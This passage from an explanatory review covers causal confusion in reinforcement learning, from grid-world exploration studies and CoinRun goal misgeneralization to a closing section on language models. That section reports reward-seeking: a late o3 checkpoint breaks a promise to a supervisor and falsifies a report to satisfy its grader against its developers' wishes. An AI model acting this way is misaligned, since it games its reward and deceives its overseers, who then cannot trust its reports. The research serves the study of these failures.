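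Suau tested this explanation by training PPO with and without normalization. Agents trained with normalization did poorly when forced off their usual paths, while those trained without it did well on and off those paths in all three grid worlds. Agents trained on raw action values did well only on their usual paths. REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method, gave similar results to PPO. Larger batches also helped agents trained on raw action values in Key2Door and Diversion, presumably because a larger batch is more likely to contain a counterexample. Batch size made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

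In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on raw action values settled on one path per signal, while those trained on advantages kept using a variety of paths. The second group's location therefore predicted the signal less well, and their data remained broader. Some of the benefit of using advantages may have come from this variety and not from the weighting of individual cases, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

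Suau's derivation assumes that states and actions are discrete and that the agent estimates Q at least partly from the rewards it receives. The formula no longer holds if a network that ignores the key also estimates Q. Suau draws no conclusions about environments more complex than the three grid worlds, and says that using advantages does not guarantee a causal representation.

Other work also links advantages to causes. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2022) interprets the advantage as the causal effect of an action on the return. In *Learning Endogenous Representation in Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Estimation*, Pan and Schölkopf divide the state into variables that the agent's actions affect and variables beyond its control. They show that the advantage can be written using only the first kind, which is generally impossible for action values. For example, if sunny weather adds 5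 to the return whatever the agent does, the action values include the 5, but it cancels out of the advantages. In a toy experiment, estimating advantages directly helped the agent learn a representation that ignored such variables.

### Exploring what the task does not require

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) argue in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that knowing about states the best policy never visits becomes useful when the agent has to act in new environments.

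They first showed this with a lookup table, which rules out confusion about features. An agent in a 5×5 grid always started in one corner during training and had to reach the goal at the other end of the same row. In the test, it started in a different corner. Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of exploring. One took a random action with probability ε. The other chose the action with the highest value of

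Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a))

where t is the number of steps so far and N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. Both methods soon solved the training task. The second also found the best path from the new corner reliably, while the first did far worse, even with its best setting, ε = 0.9.

The bonus was large compared with the goal's reward of 2. At the best value of c, 45, an action tried 100 times would have a bonus of about 14 after 10,000 steps. The agent therefore tried each action about equally often, whereas random moves left it near its starting point much of the time. Jiang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the experience needed to learn accurate values everywhere is inversely proportional to how often the agent visits the rarest state-action pair. If exploration makes that pair ten times as common, the agent needs about a tenth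 as many steps.

The choice of update also mattered. Methods that learn from whole trajectories generalized better than one-step Q-learning with random exploration, though not as well as the agent with the bonus. Jiang and colleagues suggest that with these methods, a single good trajectory can improve the value estimates of rarely visited states, which would otherwise need many visits.

For larger tasks, they developed EDE, which replaces the counts with an estimate of what the agent does not know. Several copies of the network's final layer each predict a whole distribution of returns. More data could help when these predictions differ, so the agent adds a bonus only for this disagreement. When the copies all predict a similarly wide spread of returns, the variation is probably due to chance, and exploring further would be a waste. Several workers collect data in parallel with bonuses of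 different sizes, so some keep exploring after others have settled on a policy.

Jiang and colleagues tested EDE on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, and measured performance on levels the agents had not trained on. EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the method it builds on. Results for individual games varied widely.

| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | EDE, training levels | EDE, new levels |
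|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

In BigFish and Dodgeball, EDE learned more in training than PPO and kept more of what it learned on new levels. It barely learned Miner, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of planning far ahead with this kind of method. In Heist, EDE did as well as PPO on the training levels but worse on new ones, so broader exploration did not make its policy more general. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the table cannot show how much of any difference in results comes from exploration.

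EDE also scored 11.7% on Crafter, a survival game, compared with 4.3% for Rainbow, the same learner with its original exploration. Every Crafter episode takes place in a new world, so this result is better evidence of faster learning across many worlds than of resistance to confusion. EDE with five copies is about 2.4 times slower than QR-DQN.

These experiments did not test which features the agents relied on. In a simplified version of BigFish that Jiang and colleagues describe, an agent that always swims up to eat a small fish collects data that fit both "swim up" and "avoid the big fish". If it explores enough to run into the big fish from several directions, only the second rule fits.

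### Starting from more places

In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) studied a spurious feature directly. Their agent starts at one of the four ends of a cross and must move to the centre. Each starting position has its own background colour, so on the best paths the colour always predicts the correct move. The agent can also move between the ends of the cross. If it trains on every state it can reach, it sees each of the four colours with all four positions, so the colour no longer predicts the correct move.

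A standard PPO agent learned the four training tasks perfectly but failed when the background was white. An agent that trained on more of the reachable states did much better, even though it had never seen a white background either. Exploration can therefore prepare an agent for some states it could not have visited in training, as long as it can learn from the states it can visit that a feature, here the background color, is irrelevant.

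More exploration can also worsen confusion. When Weltevrede and colleagues added random moves to DQN's replay buffer in Four Rooms, a grid world with doorways between the rooms, performance on new layouts improved slightly, but the network's value estimates became less accurate. DQN estimates the value of a move partly from its own estimate for the next state. After a random move, the agent may never have tried the move its policy would choose next, so its estimate for that state can be wrong. To fit a wrong value, the network may have to rely on a new spurious correlation, such as a particular combination of colour and position.

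Their method, Explore-Go, separates exploring from learning the task:

1. At the start of each episode, draw a random number of steps, up to a fixed maximum.
2. Explore for that many steps, ignoring the task's reward.
3. Treat the state reached as the start of the episode, and pursue the task from there.
4. Train the agent only on the data from step 3.

The agent then follows its own policy from many starting states, so its value estimates for those states become accurate. This also works for on-policy methods such as PPO, because the data still come from the current policy and only the starting states change.

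In Four Rooms, agents trained on 200 layouts and were tested on 200 others. Explore-Go improved both DQN and PPO on the new layouts, although PPO did worse in training. The comparison counted the exploration steps, so Explore-Go agents trained on less data than the others. Weltevrede and colleagues also tested the part of EDE that gives workers bonuses of different sizes. This approach explored more of the environment than Explore-Go, but its value estimates were less accurate and it generalized worse. Increasing DQN's exploration bonus had a similar result. Explore-Go also helped in a first-person navigation task, where the agent sees only what is in front of it.

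This is reasonable evidence that data variety and value accuracy both matter, though Weltevrede and colleagues say they have not fully isolated the trade-off. Most of their tasks involve reaching a particular place or position, which suits a method that changes where the agent starts. The earlier *Explore-Go* paper reports improvements in some Procgen games and none in others. It also notes that exploration steps can be wasted because the main agent doesn't learn from them.

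### Choosing what to learn from a fixed dataset

An agent that cannot collect more data can still choose which of its records to train on more often. Gupta and colleagues tested this in offline reinforcement learning, where a few informative records may be mixed in with thousands of ordinary ones.

Their method trains several networks on the same data and measures how much the networks' estimates of an action's advantage differ. The learner samples a record more often when the estimates for it differ more. Another version samples records in proportion to the network's prediction error. Neither version requires knowing in advance which feature is misleading.

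The simplest test was Traffic-World, based on a grid world that Lyle introduced in 2021. The agent drives behind other cars towards a traffic light, and a tile in the corner turns yellow whenever the car in front is stopped or blocked. Following the tile instead of the light gives the right action in 98% of the data. The evaluation consisted mainly of the rare cases where this fails, such as a red light with no car ahead.

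With uniform sampling, the learner needed four times as many training steps as it did on the same data without the tile, but the tile made little difference when sampling was based on disagreement. Although the learner had no information that the tile was misleading, records in which the driver rightly ignored the yellow tile were already among the top 2% for disagreement after one pass through the data.

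Gupta and colleagues also used the Maze game from Procgen, with 6,000 episodes where the goal was in the top right corner and 200 where it was in a random place. Active sampling matched the best result of uniform sampling in half as many steps, but the final rewards were similar. In Enduro, an Atari racing game with the previous action shown on the screen, active sampling raised the highest reward by about 40%. Active sampling with 70% of the data beat uniform sampling with all of it.

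The Enduro result probably overstates the typical benefit. Gupta and colleagues tried 20 Atari games and found that showing the learner the previous action caused confusion in only a few. They chose Enduro because the effect there was consistent. Active sampling also takes extra computation because the learner has to keep updating its scores.

An online agent could apply the same idea to its replay buffer. This might have helped DQN in the Frozen T-Maze while the buffer still held some exploratory data, but not once there was none left to sample.

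### When undirected breadth is enough

Data can be broad without including every combination of features. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, but if exploration varied them independently, any two would differ in half the states. The agent could then learn from a modest amount of data that a background colour is irrelevant. This is why broad exploration works well for a feature like the colours in the cross, where each state the agent adds is likely to help.

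Noise works less well when the decisive case takes a long sequence of unusual moves to reach. In the corridor, 20% noise produces the four wrong moves only once in 10,000 attempts. A separate phase of random moves, as in Explore-Go, would end at location 6 without the key once in 16 attempts if it lasted exactly four moves. The agent doesn't need a causal hypothesis for this, only a period in which it stops pursuing the task. But if the decisive case were 20 moves away, even purely random moves would lead straight to it only about once in a million attempts.

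A bonus for unfamiliar states can lead the agent farther, but it spreads exploration across every state the agent has not seen. This is practical in a 5×5 grid but slow in a large environment. If a building has a thousand unexplored rooms and only one contains a blue square, an agent that visits them in random order would need about 500 visits on average to find it, while an agent that already has the square's location could test whether colour matters in one visit. Directed tests are therefore most useful when informative cases are rare and the agent can roughly predict where they are.

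Weighting has a stricter limit, because it needs at least one informative case in the data. Gupta and colleagues' learner had 200 mazes with the goal in a random place. Without them, no reordering of the other 6,000 mazes could have taught it that the goal might be elsewhere.

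## Evidence from larger environments and language models

Most of the agents described so far learned in grid worlds, many of which researchers had built to expose the problem. Agents in video games, simulated robots and language models fail in similar ways, but for different reasons. Sometimes the designers kept a feature and the reward together in every training level, so no exploration could have separated them. The failure is one of exploration only when the agent's own behaviour kept the two together.

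### Agents that run past the coin

The best-known case is CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and ends the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got through the levels competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

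Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. They do not describe it as causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) does, using CoinRun as an example in which causal confusion leads an agent to pursue the wrong goal instead of failing completely.

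Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill by comparing how well an agent's path is explained by the pursuit of some goal and by an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, the goal explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a policy that went to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorized a single path and got stuck when it started somewhere new. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

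An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often, so its success rate can be misleading. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. An untrained program that only moved right and jumped right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

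Langosco and colleagues also looked at what the agent had learned to value. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates values. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin did not discernibly change them. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic gave the highest values just before the wall, but the actor went straight through it all 114 times the agent got there. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, so someone who checked only the critic would have wrongly predicted what the agent would do.

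The designers created this correlation. The agent could not move the coin, and touching it ended the level, so the agent could never see a coin anywhere else during training, whatever it did. As in the building with only red squares and blue circles, the evidence did not exist. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents did much better on the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

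A little variety in training is not always enough to stop agents from relying on a misleading cue. In Procgen's Maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner, then repeated the training with the cheese placed within larger and larger regions around that corner. The agents improved as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

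In another of their games, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, which are the only source of reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, and sometimes even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying. Exploration could not have prevented this either. In a training level with 10 chests and 5 keys, each opened chest uses up one key, so there are always 5 more unopened chests than unused keys, and the agent never sees a surplus key whatever it does. But this is not quite causal confusion, because a key does help to cause the reward as long as a chest remains for it to open.

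### Which feature the agent picks

When two features always occur together in training, the reward does not determine which one the agent will rely on. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency on a larger scale, with shape generally influencing agents' choices more than colour. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on a second object. They tested every agent with 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest. The two studies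 used different objects, so agents may not favour one kind of feature in general.

The choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the difference between two objects' scores determines how likely the agent is to choose one over the other. If a cross scores one point more than a ring, and the ring one point more than a diamond, the agent should choose the cross over the ring 73% of the time and over the diamond 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. An agent can therefore have orderly preferences between objects even though its training never required it to choose between them.

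Agents that had learned to value a feature of the first object continued to value it after training on a second object without that feature. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second object's new features. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences. Brown and Young changed the task between stages, whereas an online agent's data can also change because its policy does. If the same effect occurs in online learning, a correlation in an agent's early data could influence its behaviour long after the data have improved.

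### Correlations that depend on how the agent behaves

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Song and colleagues studied agents playing Sonic the Hedgehog, a game whose character runs through long levels. They used saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard, as well as background objects that track progress through the level.

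The correlation between the timer and the agent's position depends on both the game's design and the agent's behavior. The game displays the timer, but the time indicates where the agent is only if the agent runs through the level at about the same pace on every attempt. An agent that often stopped or turned back would weaken this correlation. The background depends on the agent's position regardless of pace. A saliency map shows that a network responds to a feature, but not whether the agent would fail if the feature became misleading.

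In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) had one trained agent control a simulated body for a while before a second agent, trained separately on the same task, took over. A PPO agent controlling a humanoid body failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests, but it failed from 81.6% of the states in which it took over from other well-trained PPO agents.

The task and the body were the same in both tests, and the other agents had reached these states by ordinary actions. The failures are therefore a large-scale example of poor out-of-trajectory generalization, and the agent's own habits are the most likely reason it had so little experience of these states. But the failures need not involve a spurious correlation, since an agent that has never leaned far to one side may not have learned how to recover its balance. To show policy confounding, researchers would also have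 to find a feature that the agent wrongly used or ignored, as Suau and colleagues did when they changed the signal in the Frozen T-Maze.

### Atari agents on altered games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) introduces HackAtari, a set of over 200 variations on Atari games, including different colour schemes and simplified rules. A human player would adapt easily to most of them, but both neural network agents and symbolic agents, which use more explicit rules, largely failed to adapt.

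These failures are widespread, but they do not all have the same cause. An agent that relied on the right objects may still fail after a change of colours because its network has never seen such images. A failure on a simplified game is stronger evidence of causal confusion, because lack of skill cannot explain it. The agent must have depended on something that the simplification removed.

In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse and colleagues found that agents had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle. Such an agent can play well against the usual opponent but badly against one that moves differently. The correlation comes mainly from the program that controls the opponent, so training against other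 opponents is the surest way to break it.

### Finding a confused policy before deployment

ReCCoVER, a program by Gajcin and Dusparic, changes a feature and then compares the trained policy with policies that learned the task without certain features, because a drop in score alone is not enough to identify its cause.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested this on policies they had deliberately confused. In the first test, a taxi picks up a passenger in a 5×5 grid and takes them to a destination. The agent sees both the destination and a description of the passenger that usually predicts it. The researchers scrambled the destination feature during training, so the agent had to rely on the description.

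ReCCoVER identified 16 important states and made an average of 8.8 altered versions of each. It detected causal confusion in four states, one for each possible destination, where the taxi was about to drop off its passenger. A policy trained without the description did much better in the altered versions of these states. ReCCoVER found no problem at the pick-up points, where the destination does not yet matter.

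In the second test, the agent drives behind another car towards a traffic light. Gajcin and Dusparic scrambled the light's colour in training, so the agent learned to copy the car in front, which works as long as that car obeys the light. ReCCoVER created a situation in which the car ran a red light, and the agent followed it. A policy without information about what the car was doing stopped correctly, but it could not do the whole task because the agent needs that information to avoid hitting the car.

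Gajcin and Dusparic therefore trained a new policy to use the light when it was red and the lead car's behaviour otherwise. ReCCoVER found no confusion in this policy. However, the lead car sometimes broke the rules during this training, so the data were broader too, and the result does not show that changing the features alone would have been enough.

To find gaps in the agent's experience, the method gives each altered state a novelty of 1/√n, where n is the number of times the state appears in the agent's recorded experience, or 1 if it never appears. It keeps altered states with a novelty above 0.9. Only states that appear once or never qualify, since two appearances reduce the novelty to 0.71.

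These tests show that ReCCoVER can find a known fault, but not how often such faults occur. Gajcin and Dusparic also made the search easier by training policies for only four of the 32 possible subsets of the taxi's five features, and three of the 64 subsets of the six traffic features. They then examined the detected cases by hand to decide where the agent should use different features. A larger system would need these steps to be automatic, and would first need a list of meaningful features to change.

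### When people's preferences supply the reward

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests on the model's code, or a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Like the agents in the games, the language model produces its own training data.

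A reward model can also learn the wrong feature. Chen and colleagues call this reward confusion, meaning causal confusion that occurs while learning a reward. They studied it in six small grid-world tasks. In one group of tasks, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If all the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, still water always accompanies success. A reward model trained on these records may then reward an agent for standing still anywhere. The behaviour that produced the data created the correlation, much as in policy confounding, although here the learner could not collect new records.

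Their remedy was to have the learner choose which records a person should compare. It picked the record whose place in a ranking would provide the most information about the reward, then requested enough comparisons to place it. In a task with a lava barrier, agents trained on the resulting reward earned an average of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning. The average rose mainly because the reward model learned the spurious goal in fewer runs. Each result comes from only five runs, so the evidence for an improvement across the six tasks is fairly weak, and all the methods did badly in the task of going to a door.

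### Changing what a language model believes about its grader

Even if a language model's grader usually rewards the right behaviour, the model could learn to aim for high scores instead of doing what its users or developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

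Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. A language model turned the description into thousands of documents, such as blog posts, memos and news articles.
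3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the two preferences were the other way round.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each showed the behaviour.

The documents describe what each authority prefers but not how AI models respond, so the model has no example to imitate. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model may recognize that as a test. In one transcript, a model said it should choose what users want because graders would reward that.

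The second authority is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader prefers may assume that users want the same thing, and follow the grader's preference in order to help them. When the two authorities want opposite things, a desire to help users no longer explains why the model follows the grader.

This is an intervention in the sense used earlier, since the experimenters set a belief from outside and observe what changes. They measure the effect as

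logit R(grader prefers f, other prefers not-f) − logit R(grader prefers not-f, other prefers f)

where R is how often the model shows behaviour f, and logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive result means that the model follows the grader more than the other authority. The logit keeps the measure useful when a behaviour is already very common or rare.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or the developer's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it showed a slight preference for the grader in the version trained to please users. They attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader. This is plausible, but it means that the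 sign of a single measurement can differ from what a model was trained to do, so changes between versions are more informative.

### What changed during OpenAI's training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 models from each checkpoint, covering every pair of the four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) with each of three features of coding style, in both directions. The features were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks.

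Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly on average. Their preferences among the other three authorities changed comparatively little, so the models were not simply responding more strongly to new beliefs in general. The trend was clear on short programming tasks, but the evidence was mixed on some more realistic exercises.

Højmark and colleagues then tested a moral choice. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. The last column is calculated from these percentages.

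| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In the left-hand column, leadership wanted honesty, so the late checkpoint usually went against what it believed its developers wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern. However, both versions of the documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two versions is therefore more reliable than either percentage alone.

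Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents its grader internally, and that suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests the model was using the information, not merely storing it.

The effect may not occur in every model trained this way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models differ in many ways, including their training, so these two results cannot show how common the effect is or which part of training produces it.

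### Why more varied training may not help

Højmark and colleagues do not call reward-seeking causal confusion, and reward-seeking differs from the earlier examples in what causes the reward. In CoinRun, the coin caused the reward, and reaching the end of the level did not. In a language model's training, the grader's judgement does cause the reward, so a model that tested hypotheses about where its reward came from would correctly conclude that it should satisfy the grader. If the model is confused about anything, it is about what makes a response good, because the grader's approval usually accompanies a good response but doesn't make it good.

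In CoinRun, designers could move the coin so that running to the right no longer reliably earned the reward. They cannot separate reward from satisfying the grader in this way, because a language model earns its reward by satisfying the grader on every task. Højmark and colleagues conclude that expanding the range of training tasks may fail to remove reward-seeking, since training cannot penalize a model that correctly anticipates what the grader will reward. If the grader is flawed, training even rewards the model for departing from its developers' intentions.

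A greater variety of environments could also make the problem worse. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking, because following the grader's preferences scores well across many environments. Variety might favour such a strategy because a trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in a smaller share of episodes. If a model trains on 10,000 episodes divided equally among 10 environments, that trick can earn reward in at most 1,000 episodes. With 100 environments, the limit falls to 100, while a strategy that works everywhere can still earn reward in all 10,000.

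Varied training environments therefore discourage reliance on features that predict reward in only some environments, such as the position of a coin, and encourage reliance on anything that predicts it in all of them. An understanding of what users want might also become more common, because it is useful in many environments. Counting environments does not show which of the two would become more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and such measurements could help settle the question.

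Exploration may still affect the outcome. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which of a model's motivations the reward function evaluates. "Motivations" here means internal features that influence a model's responses at a high level, without implying that it has feelings. If a model thinks about its grader in every response it tries, training cannot reinforce a response that comes from concern for the user, because the model never produces one. If the model tried both kinds of response, training could reinforce the second kind. But if both earn the same score, the reward alone does not favor the second.
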